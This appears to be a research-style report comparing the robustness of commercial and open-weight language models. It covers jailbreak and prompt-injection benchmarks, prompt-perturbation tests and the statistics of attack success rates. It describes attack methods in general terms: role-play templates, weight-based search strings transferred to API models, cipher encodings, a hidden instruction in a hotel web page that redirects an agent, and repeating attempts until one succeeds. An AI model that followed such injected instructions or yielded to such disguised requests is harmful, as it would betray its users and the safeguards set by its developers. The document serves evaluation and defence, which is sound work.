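# Comparing the robustness of commercial and open-weight language models under adversarial prompts

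## What is compared, and how a robustness test is put together

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on huge amounts of text. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify them. With a commercial or closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's app or programming interface (API), or through an authorised host. An adversarial prompt is an input written or altered to make a model answer wrongly or break its rules. A model is robust to the extent that it withstands such prompts.

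Models have to be classed as open-weight or closed individually, because the same company often offers both kinds. OpenAI publishes the weights of GPT-OSS 120B but not those of GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google publishes the weights of Gemma but only sells access to Gemini. A model offered through an API isn't necessarily closed, since hosting companies such as Together AI sell access to open-weight models that their customers could run themselves.

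Buyers often have to choose between commercial and open-weight models. A hospital that wants a chatbot for patients can pay a developer for each answer, or it can run a downloaded model on its own machines and keep the records in the building. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces a safety index covering both kinds of model to help users and decision-makers choose among them. Regulators worry that nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have copied it, whereas the developer of a commercial model can patch it or cut off a customer. Researchers mostly want to know why some models resist adversarial prompts and others don't. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) compared 33 models and found that robustness did not correlate with size within a family of related models but differed a great deal between families, which suggests that training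 data and methods are the cause.

These purposes require testing different things. The hospital needs to know how the whole service behaves, including any filters the seller has put around the model. A regulator assessing a published model has to consider the bare weights, because an attacker who downloads them can leave the filters out. A single league table is unlikely to serve both.

### Two meanings of robustness

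Researchers use the word "robustness" for two different properties. One is accuracy under disturbance, which means the model still does its task correctly when someone adds typing errors, synonyms or an irrelevant sentence to the prompt. The other is firmness, which means the model still refuses harmful requests when someone disguises them. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *JailbreakBench* when they contrast their own test of refusals with PromptBench, an earlier library that tests models on adversarial prompts but not on attempts to get round a refusal.

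Suppose a museum wants a chatbot that never reveals the answers to its children's quiz. One model adds up ticket prices correctly even when the visitor misspells every other word. It refuses to give the quiz answers when a child asks directly, but reveals them when the child asks as part of a role-play. A second model never reveals the answers, however the request is framed, but gets the ticket total wrong when the message contains a typo. Whether either model counts as robust depends on which failure matters to the museum.

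Some evidence suggests that models' capability is only weakly related to their resistance to attack. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that scores on capability benchmarks account for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). Capability is not the same as accuracy under altered prompts, so this evidence is only indirect.

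A model that is weak in the first sense can appear strong in the second. Some attacks hide a request in a code or cipher, and a model that fails to decode it will give a muddled, harmless answer, which a test counts as safe. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) suggest this as a possible reason why encoding attacks had little success against the models they tested in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a study for the non-profit consortium MLCommons.

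### Who the attacker is

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get content that the developer trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. For example, a user might ask an assistant to find a quiet hotel, and one hotel's page might contain a hidden instruction to rank that hotel first. If the assistant follows the instruction, its recommendation contains no harmful content, so a test that counts refusals would miss the attack.

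Injection therefore needs its own tests. Maple and colleagues point to AgentDojo, which tests injection attacks and defences on agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), and WASP, which does the same for agents that browse the web. WASP separates cases in which the hidden text only diverts the agent from cases in which the attacker gets the intended result. A simple count of harmful answers does not show this distinction.

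Published results sometimes mix up the two terms. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which reports results for user-written attacks, calls its score a rating after "prompt injection". A company could mistake that score for evidence of how an email-reading assistant handles attacks contained in the emails, which the benchmark does not test.

### One request, from list to score

A tester might want to know whether two models will write a fraudulent email. The tester has downloaded one model onto their own machine and uses the other through an API.

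The requests used in a robustness test come from a list based on someone's rules about what is forbidden. Mazeika and colleagues used the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, while Chao and colleagues used only OpenAI's. The choice of policy hardly matters for fraud, which nearly every developer forbids, but on borderline requests a model can lose marks for breaking a rule that its own developer never adopted.

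The selection of prompts also matters. Maple and colleagues tested roughly 12,000 prompts on 12 systems, kept those that drew an unsafe answer from at least two systems, and favoured the ones that most systems answered safely. Models usually refuse the selected requests when a user states them plainly, so the test can show whether an attack gets past those refusals.

Test prompts are easier to keep private when testers can download the model and run it themselves. Prompts sent to an API go through the provider's servers, and the provider may store them and later train on them. Maple and colleagues left closed models out of their benchmark partly to control data retention and partly because terms of service may forbid adversarial testing.

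The tester then sends the request unchanged or alters it with an attack. The attack may be a fixed role-play template, a rewording by a second language model, or a search that uses the target's own weights to find a string of characters that makes compliance more likely. A weight-based search works directly only on a model whose weights the tester holds. To attack a model behind an API, the tester has to develop the string on an open-weight model and hope it works on the target too, as Chao and colleagues did when they built strings on the open-weight Vicuna and sent them to OpenAI's models. The same named attack can therefore be run directly on an open-weight model but only transferred to a commercial one.

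**The target system.** What receives the altered request is a model together with its settings. These include:

- the system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the conversation and that users usually cannot see;
- the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the model's;
- the temperature, which governs how much chance enters into the choice of words;
- whether the model reasons at length before it answers.

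The tester controls every setting on a downloaded model. When a model is offered through an API, the company fixes some settings, does not have to disclose them, and may add filters. A single setting can change the results greatly. Cisco found that turning on reasoning cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast, a closed model, by about 45 percentage points. The choice of machine seems to matter much less. When Chao and colleagues compared open-weight models on a hosting service with copies on their own hardware, attack success rates differed by at most 3 percentage points.

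A downloaded model stays the same over time, but a company can change the model behind an API name. After Chao and colleagues released their attack prompts, the success rate of one attack on OpenAI's models dropped to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the models. API scores therefore need a test date. Provider changes can also disrupt tests of hosted open-weight models. Maple and colleagues lost two of their ten chosen models when Together AI changed its catalogue.

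The tester has to decide how much of the model's response to collect. Mazeika and colleagues found that output length could shift measured attack success by up to 30% when the test searched for set phrases. When the model is accessed through an API, the tester may get back an error code or a stock message from a filter instead of the model's own answer. The score can depend on whether the tester counts this as a refusal, resends the request or drops the case.

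A judge, which may be a person, a word list, a classifier or another language model, then decides whether the attack has succeeded. HarmBench counts even a clumsy fraudulent email as a success because it requires only a clear attempt, while a stricter judge would require the email to be usable. The tester normally applies the same judge to both models, so the form of access matters less at this step. But if the judge itself is behind an API, its owner can change it between tests. Chao and colleagues chose the open-weight Llama 3 70B over GPT-4 partly for this reason, after finding that the two agreed with human experts about equally often.

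**The score.** Most testers report an attack success rate, the share of requests or attempts that the judge counts as successes. Maple and colleagues also subtract. They take the share of acceptable ("non-violating") responses to the plain requests, NVR_baseline, and the share under attack, NVR_attack, and call the difference the Resilience Gap:

RG = NVR_baseline − NVR_attack

Across the eight models tested, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% before the attack to 18.65% after it, a gap of 7.57 points. The researchers warn against treating these rates as precise, because the automated judge made many errors. A small gap is also hard to interpret on its own, because a model that was already unsafe before the attack has less room to get worse.

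Other scores measure different things. Artificial Analysis's score counts both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones, giving more weight to the refusals. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to break them reliably.

Averaging can flatten large differences. The Future of Life Institute (2025) published scores from HELM Safety, a collection of five tests that Stanford University runs, with 1 as the best possible mark. Six models had results:

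| Model | Weights | HarmBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Closed | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Grok-4 | Closed | 0.40 | 0.84 |

The HarmBench scores span 58 points, but the averages span only 14 because every model scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests. A buyer who saw only the averages would think the models were much more alike than they are. The closed models are at the top and bottom of the table, with the open models between them.

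### What the standard suites fix and what they leave open

A suite standardizes some of these steps so that different testers can get comparable numbers. HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the jailbreak part of MLCommons' AILuminate family differ in what they standardize.

| | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | AILuminate Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 510 harmful, 110 of them with images | 100 harmful, 100 harmless on the same topics | 264 harmful, 24 for each of 11 hazards |
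| Attacks | 18 methods in the original comparison | Open to submissions, with a public archive of prompts | 12 secret attacks, 11 of them in the results |
| Models in the published test | 24 open, 9 closed | 2 open, 2 closed | 8 open |
| Output settings | 512 tokens (word fragments), no random choice of words | 150 tokens, no random choice of words, set system prompts | Same settings for plain and attacked requests |
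| Judge | A specially trained Llama 2 13B, plus a text-matching check for copyright | Llama 3 70B with set instructions | A group of language models, details secret |
| Latest version | 1.0, February 2024 | Requests last updated September 2024 | 1.0, October 2026 |

HarmBench has the widest range of requests. It includes 200 ordinary ones, 100 about copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of background material, and the 110 with images. The background passages make the requests harder to satisfy with a search engine. In a small check, one of the researchers spent ten minutes on each of 20 such requests and found no answers, but found answers to half of the requests from AdvBench, an older collection. Testers choose the attacks and the system to attack, so a "HarmBench score" means little unless the tester names both. The Center for AI Safety (2024), which maintains the code, lists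 no release after version 1.0, though the HELM scores show that testers were still using the requests in late 2025.

Chao and colleagues do not fix the set of attacks in JailbreakBench, because they argue that a serious attacker adapts to each defence. However, an attacker may not change the system prompt or write the opening words of the model's answer. The harmless requests guard against models that score well by refusing everything. For example, one harmful request asks for a plan for a fake charity, and its harmless counterpart asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Llama 2 7B refused more than 60% of the harmless requests and Vicuna 13B only 9%, which makes Llama 2's better record against some of the attacks less impressive.

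AILuminate consists of two tests. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) introduced the older one, AILuminate Safety, in *AILuminate*. It consists of undisguised hazardous requests in 12 categories. MLCommons keeps half of the test's 24,000 prompts per language private so developers cannot train on them. Grades run from Poor to Excellent, and most are relative. "Good", for example, means roughly as many violations as a reference built from the best small open-weight models. OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0* notes that testers can apply the test to a bare model or to a system with filters. The choice can change the grade.

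The version 1.0 results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* list open-weight and closed models together. Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B and Anthropic's closed Claude 3.5 Sonnet both received "Very Good", while the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o both received "Good". These grades are for undisguised requests, so they don't show how the models compare under attack. Version 1.1 of the Safety test added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), and the current jailbreak benchmark scores responses using version 1.4 of the assessment standard.

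The jailbreak benchmark adds attacks to plain requests of this kind. Its first draft, version 0.5 of October 2025, did not name the models. Version 0.7, in February 2026, added a classification of attacks but no new results, and version 1.0 followed in October 2026 with named models. The benchmark is the most recent of these suites, and its errors are measured with some care, but its results include no closed models, so they cannot yet show whether open or closed models are more robust.

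The only current comparisons of commercial and open-weight models are rankings, each with its own requests and rules. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private. By late 2026 it had 78 model reports, each labelled by whether the model's weights are closed. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through the developers' own APIs and runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers.

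## Response accuracy and context preservation under altered prompts

PromptBench is the best-known test of whether a model still answers correctly when a prompt is reworded. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *PromptRobust*, a paper originally titled *PromptBench*. They wanted to imitate the typos, odd synonyms and clumsy phrasing of ordinary users.

Each input in PromptBench consists of an instruction, such as a request to label a film review as positive or negative, and an item, in this case the review. The researchers changed only the instruction. Hundreds of items share the same instruction, so a single bad change can spoil the answers to all of them. The examples below start from an instruction to "calculate the answer" to a maths problem.

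| Level | Method | Change | Average accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | "instructor" becomes "instructorr" | 21% |
| Character | DeepWordBug | "answer" becomes "answex" | 17% |
| Word | TextFooler | "answer" becomes "address" | 31% |
| Word | BertAttack | "answer" becomes "sum" | 33% |
| Sentence | CheckList | A random string of letters and digits at the end | 12% |
| Sentence | StressTest | "and false is not true" at the end | 11% |
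| Meaning | Translation into English from six languages | The whole instruction becomes "Compute the result of" | 22% |

The methods for characters and words use a search program that tries changes to the instruction, checks how many items the model now gets wrong, and keeps the changes that cause the most errors. The search uses only the model's answers, not its weights, so a tester can in principle run it against a commercial model. But it takes a lot of computation, with an average of about 100 passes through the test items to produce one altered instruction.

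### The performance drop rate

Zhu and colleagues express each result as a performance drop rate (PDR):

PDR = 1 − (accuracy with the altered prompt ÷ accuracy with the original prompt)

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% has lost a quarter of it, so its PDR is 25%. If the altered prompt improves accuracy, the PDR is negative. For translation and reading comprehension, the task's usual quality score replaces accuracy in the calculation.

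Dividing by the original accuracy makes easy and hard tasks comparable, but it can also make a weak model look better than a strong one. Suppose two models take a test of 100 four-choice questions. Model A gets 90 right with the original prompt and 72 with the altered one, a PDR of 20%. Model B falls from 40 to 36, a PDR of 10%. B looks twice as robust by this measure, but it answers half as many of the altered questions correctly, so A is the better choice for anyone who needs right answers to badly typed prompts.

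B's advantage comes from guessing. A model that picks at random gets about 25 of the 100 questions right, however badly someone mangles the prompt, so it can hardly lose those marks. Subtracting the chance level from every score removes them:

Chance-corrected drop = 1 − (altered accuracy − chance) ÷ (original accuracy − chance)

Model A now goes from 65 to 47, a drop of about 28%, and model B from 15 to 11, a drop of about 27%, so the two drops are nearly equal. However, the corrected figure is unstable for a model that scores close to chance. One more wrong answer on the altered test would move B from 27% to 33%, but A only from 28% to 29%. Testers should publish the original and altered accuracies as well, so that readers can see how much accuracy each model could lose. The main table of PromptBench's *Adversarial Prompt Leaderboard* gives only the drop rates.

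Some other formulas are worse. Pei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SelfPrompt*, compared two versions of GPT-4o with small open-weight models. With O for accuracy on the original prompts and A for accuracy on the altered ones, their robustness score is:

R = sin[(π/2) × A × (1 − O^1.7 ÷ 1.7)]

The score is meant to reward models that lose little accuracy, so a high O lowers it, but this happens even when a model loses none. A model with 100% accuracy on both sets of prompts scores 0.60, while a model with 70% on both scores 0.68.

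Pei and colleagues found that the smaller of two Gemma 2 models was the more robust on biology and medicine. The smaller model also lost less plain accuracy (2.6 points against 4.9 on medical statements), so the robustness formula doesn't fully explain the result. The researchers suggest that the small model understood too little of the specialised text for the altered wording to mislead it. If they are right, the result has little to do with robustness as a user would understand it. The models are also hard to compare because each wrote its own altered prompts. Pei and colleagues filtered the prompts for fluency and closeness of meaning, but a model that writes weak attacks may still have faced an easier test.

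### What PromptBench found, and whom it attacked

Zhu and colleagues started with nine models and dropped three that did badly even on the original prompts. These are the average drop rates for the rest:

| Model | Weights | Model on which the search ran | Average PDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 | Open | UL2 | 8% |
| GPT-4 | Closed | ChatGPT | 8% |
| T5-large | Open | T5-large | 13% |
| ChatGPT | Closed | ChatGPT | 18% |
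| Llama 2 13B | Open | Llama 2 13B | 51% |
| Vicuna 13B | Open | Vicuna 13B | 69% |

All six models are now obsolete, so the results are only of historical interest. Even when the models were current, the commercial ones had no consistent advantage. The open-weight UL2 tied with GPT-4, and T5-large, which has under a billion parameters, did better than ChatGPT.

The tie is misleading because the search optimised UL2's prompts on UL2 itself but GPT-4's prompts on ChatGPT. Running the search on GPT-4 would have cost too much. The researchers justified the substitution on the grounds that altered prompts transfer between models, but the effect was marginal in their own transfer experiment, and they acknowledge that weak transfer may explain GPT-4's good result.

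The transfer experiment allows a comparison on more equal terms. Averaged over the seven methods, prompts optimised on ChatGPT reduced UL2's performance by about 2%, T5-large's by about 3% and GPT-4's by 8%. On that evidence GPT-4 was the least robust of the three, the reverse of what the headline figures suggest. The comparison is only rough, because results varied widely between prompts and the researchers tested GPT-4 on smaller samples (200 items for most tasks, against up to 1,000 for the open-weight models).

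Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut the average drop from about 33% to 21%. A tester who gave examples to only one of two equally robust models would create a gap of that size between them.

### Answers that are wrong for other reasons

A drop in accuracy shows a lack of robustness only if the altered prompt still has the same correct answer. TextFooler's version of the maths instruction is to calculate "the address", and a model that takes this literally is arguably following the instruction. Because the search keeps whatever lowers accuracy, it will tend to find changes that alter the task as well as those that only confuse the model.

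Zhu and colleagues asked five people to compare 100 altered prompts with the originals, and the evaluators accepted at least 85% of them. In one rejected prompt, the instruction was to "pause between" positive and negative instead of choosing. Excluding the unacceptable prompts barely changed the averages (BertAttack's fell from 33% to 31%), so changed meanings don't explain most of PromptBench's result.

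In other tests the problem may be larger. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a 2021 survey, cites evidence that many altered examples either had a different correct label or left human raters disagreeing about it. The same problem can affect coding tasks. *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) reports a manual check in which one toolkit's alterations generally kept the meaning, while synonyms and character changes from a more aggressive one sometimes damaged it.

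An altered prompt can be very similar to the original and still have a different correct label, so checking similarity is not enough. In an example from *NLP Verification* (2024), the original question asks whether the listener is a computer or a human, and the altered version asks whether a computer with feelings would be a machine or a person. Both annotators rated the two as very similar, but both thought the correct label had changed. A sounder check is to have people answer both the altered items and the originals, as *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) proposes. The originals are included because people make mistakes on those too.

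**Format errors.** In many tests, a program marks the answers and may look for one exact word or letter. A model that replies "I'd call this a favourable review" when the program expects "positive" gets no credit. Zhu and colleagues' figures contain clear signs of this. With unaltered instructions, Vicuna scored 21% on sorting reviews into positive and negative, where guessing would score about 50%. Most of its replies probably matched neither label, since it seems unlikely that Vicuna understood the reviews but reversed its verdicts.

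GPT-4 showed the same pattern in an additional experiment that altered both the instructions and the reviews. Its accuracy on the sentiment task was 0% with BertAttack's instructions and 2% with TextFooler's. The alterations probably stopped GPT-4 from answering in the expected format. This is a problem for a company whose software reads the answers automatically, but a person reading them might not notice any failure. The chance correction is also invalid here, because it only works if a model that fails at the task still picks one of the options.

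Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, measured how much the scoring method affects results. They gave seven models the same questions under 12 differently worded instructions, then scored the answers by conventional rules and again with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of the open-weight Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across wordings under the conventional rules. Under the judge, it averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point. The rankings of the four open-weight models also became much more consistent, with the average rank correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92 (1 means identical rankings).

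The conventional rule for multiple-choice questions was to compare the probabilities that the model assigned to the options. Hua and colleagues applied it only to the open-weight models. Commercial APIs often don't reveal those probabilities. If a tester scored open-weight models by probabilities and commercial models by their written answers, the open-weight models could look much more sensitive to wording even if only the scoring differed. Rigid rules don't always distort results. On a set of maths problems where the program recognised equivalent expressions, the rule and the judge gave almost the same results.

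Hua and colleagues conclude that reported sensitivity to wording may come more from how models are evaluated than from a flaw in the models. That seems right for average scores, but their human check is less reassuring about individual questions. Annotators marked the answers Gemma 2 gave to 50 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with each question asked in all 12 wordings. Only 52% of the questions got the same verdict for every wording.

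A model may have been trained on the questions and instructions that PromptBench uses to test it. Developers train models on text from the open web, and many of PromptBench's questions come from older public datasets. Its instructions are public too, and Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts lists of them with the accuracy each one achieved.

This contamination can raise or lower the drop rate. If a model has memorized the answers, it may give them even when the instruction is badly worded, and so look robust. Zhu and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results. But if the model has learned to respond only to the familiar wording, its original score is inflated, and a small change in wording causes a large drop. A tester can't tell from the drop rate alone which has happened.

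UL2 and T5-large had a related advantage. Google had fine-tuned the tested versions on Flan, a large collection of tasks with many differently worded instructions. Flan includes some of the datasets that PromptBench uses, so the test closely resembled the models' training. Such training is a legitimate way to make a model robust on those tasks, but the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform on others.

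Publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal whether it was trained on the test questions. New, private questions are the best remedy, although testing a commercial model means sending them to its provider. Newly altered versions of public questions are only a partial remedy, because the model may still know the answers.

### How current models respond

Newer models still lose accuracy when someone alters the prompt, and the losses don't divide neatly between commercial and open-weight models. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested two commercial models and six open-weight ones on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They made four types of change:

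- typos, split or merged words, and extra spaces within the text;
- padding, meaning stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end;
- added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase;
- paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote.

For each type, they recorded how far the most damaging variant lowered the original score. The table gives the average drops in percentage points.

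| Model | Weights | Typos and spacing | Padding | Added material | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 32B | Open | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Open | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| Qwen 4B | Open | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
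| Qwen 8B | Open | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.5 |

Padding is the only change that separates the commercial models from the open-weight ones. It lowered the commercial models' scores by less than 2 points and the open-weight models' scores by between 5 and 22. Typos hurt every model by a similar amount, and only GPT-5 lost more than about a point when prompts were paraphrased. The last column gives padding the same weight as typos, so it would be of little use to a company whose customers type carelessly.

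GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, since Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning, as many testers do to save money. They checked the alterations more thoroughly than Zhu and colleagues had. A language model reviewed 100 examples of each alteration on each test, and three experts reviewed smaller samples of the riskiest types. In 99.8% of the cases judged, the altered question kept all the information needed to answer it.

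A single alteration to the prompt also changed the order of the models in 63% of cases. Someone choosing between two models with nearly equal scores may therefore be relying on how the prompts happened to be worded.

Romanou and colleagues also looked at whether the same questions kept going wrong. They split the variation in right and wrong answers into two parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between wordings of the same question

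Two models tested on several wordings of the same 100 questions could each get half of their answers right. One might get the same 50 questions right in every wording, so all its variation lies between questions. The other might get every question right in half of the wordings, so all its variation lies between wordings, and nobody could rely on any single answer from it. For some models in *Brittlebench*, wording accounted for up to half of the total variation in accuracy. This is an upper limit, because the researchers ran each prompt only once and some answers may have changed by chance.

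Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of random made-up words in front of ordinary test questions. To account for chance, they sampled 20 answers to each question with the added words and 20 without them, then subtracted an estimate of the change that sampling alone would produce. Average accuracy hardly changed for most models, and for GPT-5.5 it changed by less than a percentage point on each of the four tests. But many individual questions became easier or harder, and these gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

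Two measures bring out what the average conceals. If Δᵢ is the change in a model's chance of answering question i correctly, then:

instability = average of |Δᵢ| over all questions

worst-tail degradation = average fall among the 10% of questions that suffer most

Suppose the chance of success falls from 100% to 50% on one question and rises from 50% to 100% on another. The average change is zero, but the instability is 50%.

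On GPQA, worst-tail degradation was lowest for two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (7.7%) and GPT-OSS 120B (8.5%). It was 12.2% for GPT-5.5 and between 21% and 23% for the other four commercial models. Mistral Large 3, also open-weight, had by far the highest, at 53.2%. The order was different on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 27.4% in the worst tail and GPT-5.4 lost only 7.4%. GPT-OSS also had some advantage because its reasoning can't be switched off entirely. When Zhang and colleagues allowed GPT-5.4 a little reasoning, its instability fell sharply.

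As with the drop rate, a weak model can look stable because it had few correct answers to begin with. GPT-4.1 had low instability on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, but it answered only 3.8% of the questions correctly before the prompts were altered. Testers also can't assume that the questions that cause problems for one model will cause problems for another. On SimpleQA and on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, the average correlation between models in how results changed on each question was zero.

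Older models seem to have been much less robust to distractions. The Decoder reported on an experiment in which irrelevant context cut the number of maths problems solved by about 56% on average. The open-weight Mixtral was affected most, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell by up to 62.5%. Models have probably improved since, but the two experiments used different distractions and questions, so comparing their results doesn't show how much. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the older open-weight models, produced no response, rather than a wrong one, when given irrelevant context.

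Training a model further to follow instructions doesn't always make it more robust. Zhang and colleagues compared raw models with versions that developers had trained this way. Gemma 4 12B's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 58.5% to 78.5%, but its worst-tail degradation also rose, from 24.5% to 40.7%. Outsiders can make this comparison only when a developer publishes both versions.

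### Measuring whether a model preserves context

Users expect a model to answer each question correctly and to keep to the facts, conditions and purpose they gave earlier. Researchers have no standard measure of the second ability, context preservation, and the measures they use can give conflicting results.

| Measure | What the tester compares | What a high score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The wording or numerical representation of two texts | A changed number or a missing "not" |
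| Consistency | Final answers to several paraphrases of one question | The same mistake every time |
| Constraints kept | The latest answer with the conditions set in earlier turns | Errors on points for which the user set no condition |
| Faithfulness | Claims in the answer with a text the user supplied | Errors in the supplied text |

Suppose a caterer pastes a supplier's product list into a chat and tells the assistant that one guest can't eat nuts. Several messages later, the caterer asks for a dessert. The assistant recommends the marzipan cake, which the list wrongly describes as nut-free.

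Recommending the marzipan cake is perfectly faithful to the list, which treats it as nut-free. If the caterer asks in five different ways and gets the same answer each time, the assistant is also consistent. A checker who relies on the list would conclude that the answer meets the nut-free condition, but one who knows that marzipan contains almonds would disagree. The best reply would contradict the list and suggest something else. It would score lower on faithfulness but might prevent the guest from having an allergic reaction.

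Similarity scores can misjudge whether two responses agree in meaning. The tester usually converts each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two lists. "The cake contains nuts" and "the cake contains no nuts" share nearly all their words and may score as similar. "Serve fruit salad" and "I'd go with chopped mango and berries" may score as less similar, although either would suit the guest.

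*Context Curves Behavior* (2026) applies this technique to conversations with commercial models. It measures the average similarity between prompt and response with the earlier conversation included, minus the average without it. A positive number means that the history brings responses closer to the latest prompt. A model could score well by repeating the user's question, so the measure doesn't show whether it preserves earlier facts. In discussions of philosophy, GPT-5.2 scored +0.31 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored −0.04, yet Claude Opus gave the most consistently good responses in a preliminary rating. The measure describes a style of conversation and doesn't rank models by quality. The study includes no open-weight models, so it can't show how they compare with commercial ones.

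Tests with several turns are closer to ordinary use. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) reports that accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by up to 73% for some models, and by up to 32% for GPT-4o, when the questions were part of longer conversations. But accuracy doesn't measure whether a model remembered what the user had said, since it might recall every detail and still reason badly, or forget the details and guess right.

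Using context can also conflict with resisting distraction. When Zhang and colleagues preceded a question with 20 unrelated questions and answers, the ideal model would have ignored them all. In the caterer's conversation, it has to use a condition from several messages back. If a measure counts all influence from earlier text as good, it will favour easily distracted models, but counting it all as bad will favour models that fail to use earlier context. A tester has to specify which parts of the context should affect the response before measuring whether they did.

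### Two comparisons that leave the measures undefined

The 2024 preprint *A Comparative Analysis of Large Language Models to Evaluate Robustness and Reliability* (Goto, Ono and Morita) compares Google Gemini, ChatGPT-4, Microsoft's Phi-1.5 and the open-weight Mixtral, which it calls "Mistral 8x7B", on what it describes as the PromptBench dataset. The abstract mentions changes to syntax, changes to meaning and contextually misleading cues, and it reports notable differences between the models. It doesn't define robustness or reliability or give scores, sample sizes or exact model versions, which readers need before using the comparison.

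The other preprint by Goto, Ono and Morita is about cybersecurity and covers ChatGPT-4, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Mixtral. Its abstract does list accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (which combines precision and recall) as measures, but it doesn't define them for the task, and again it gives no versions, sample sizes or results.

The measures are hard to interpret without the missing definitions. Precision and recall require a positive category, which maths problems don't have. When a model sorts film reviews, precision could be the share of reviews it labels positive that are positive, and recall the share of positive reviews that it finds. In a cybersecurity study, the positive category might be attacks that the model recognised, so an F1 of 0.8 would mean something different there than it would for film reviews.

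The model names are also vague. Gemini was already a family of models in early 2024, and "ChatGPT-4" could refer to the app or to one of several versions of GPT-4 available through an API. Mixtral comes in a raw version and one trained to follow instructions, which matters because Zhu and colleagues found that the instruction-trained Llama 2 generally withstood altered prompts better than the raw one. Phi-1.5 is also far smaller than the other models, so any gap between them could be due to size.

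"PromptBench" can refer to many different tests, because its users choose among seven attack methods, 13 datasets and several types of instruction. They also choose whether to run a new search on each model or reuse prompts optimised on other models. If Goto and colleagues reused prompts for every model, the comparison would be fairer than the one between UL2 and GPT-4, but the attacks would probably be weak. Mixing new and reused prompts would favour the models that got the reused ones.

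For context preservation, a "misleading cue" might mean one of PromptBench's irrelevant sentences, which a good answer ignores, or a false premise, which a good answer corrects. The cybersecurity claim needs particular caution because Zhu and colleagues designed PromptBench to imitate users' mistakes, and resistance to typos is poor evidence of resistance to an attacker. Neither abstract identifies which models did best, so neither can support a claim that commercial or open-weight models are more robust.

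## Attack success rates: attempts, requests and sampling error

Tests of refusal usually give the attacker several tries, because a real attacker who is refused can ask again. Testers can then calculate the attack success rate (ASR) in two ways, which can give very different numbers for the same responses.

Suppose a tester sends n harmful requests to a model and collects K responses to each. The rate per attempt counts responses:

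ASR per attempt = successful responses ÷ (n × K)

The rate per request counts requests:

ASR per request = requests with at least one successful response ÷ n

If a tester collects ten responses to each of ten requests and ten of the 100 attempts succeed, the success rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per request is 100% if every request succeeded once, but 10% if all ten successes came from the same request. Readers need to know the number of attempts per request (K) and how the tester combined them, but they often can't find out. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature for *Comparison requires valid measurement* and found that papers frequently define the rate ambiguously and that the code released with them often omits the calculation.

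### From one attempt to many

If one attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, the chance that all K of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself K times. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A request that succeeds 1% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 98% in 392, even though the model's robustness stays the same.

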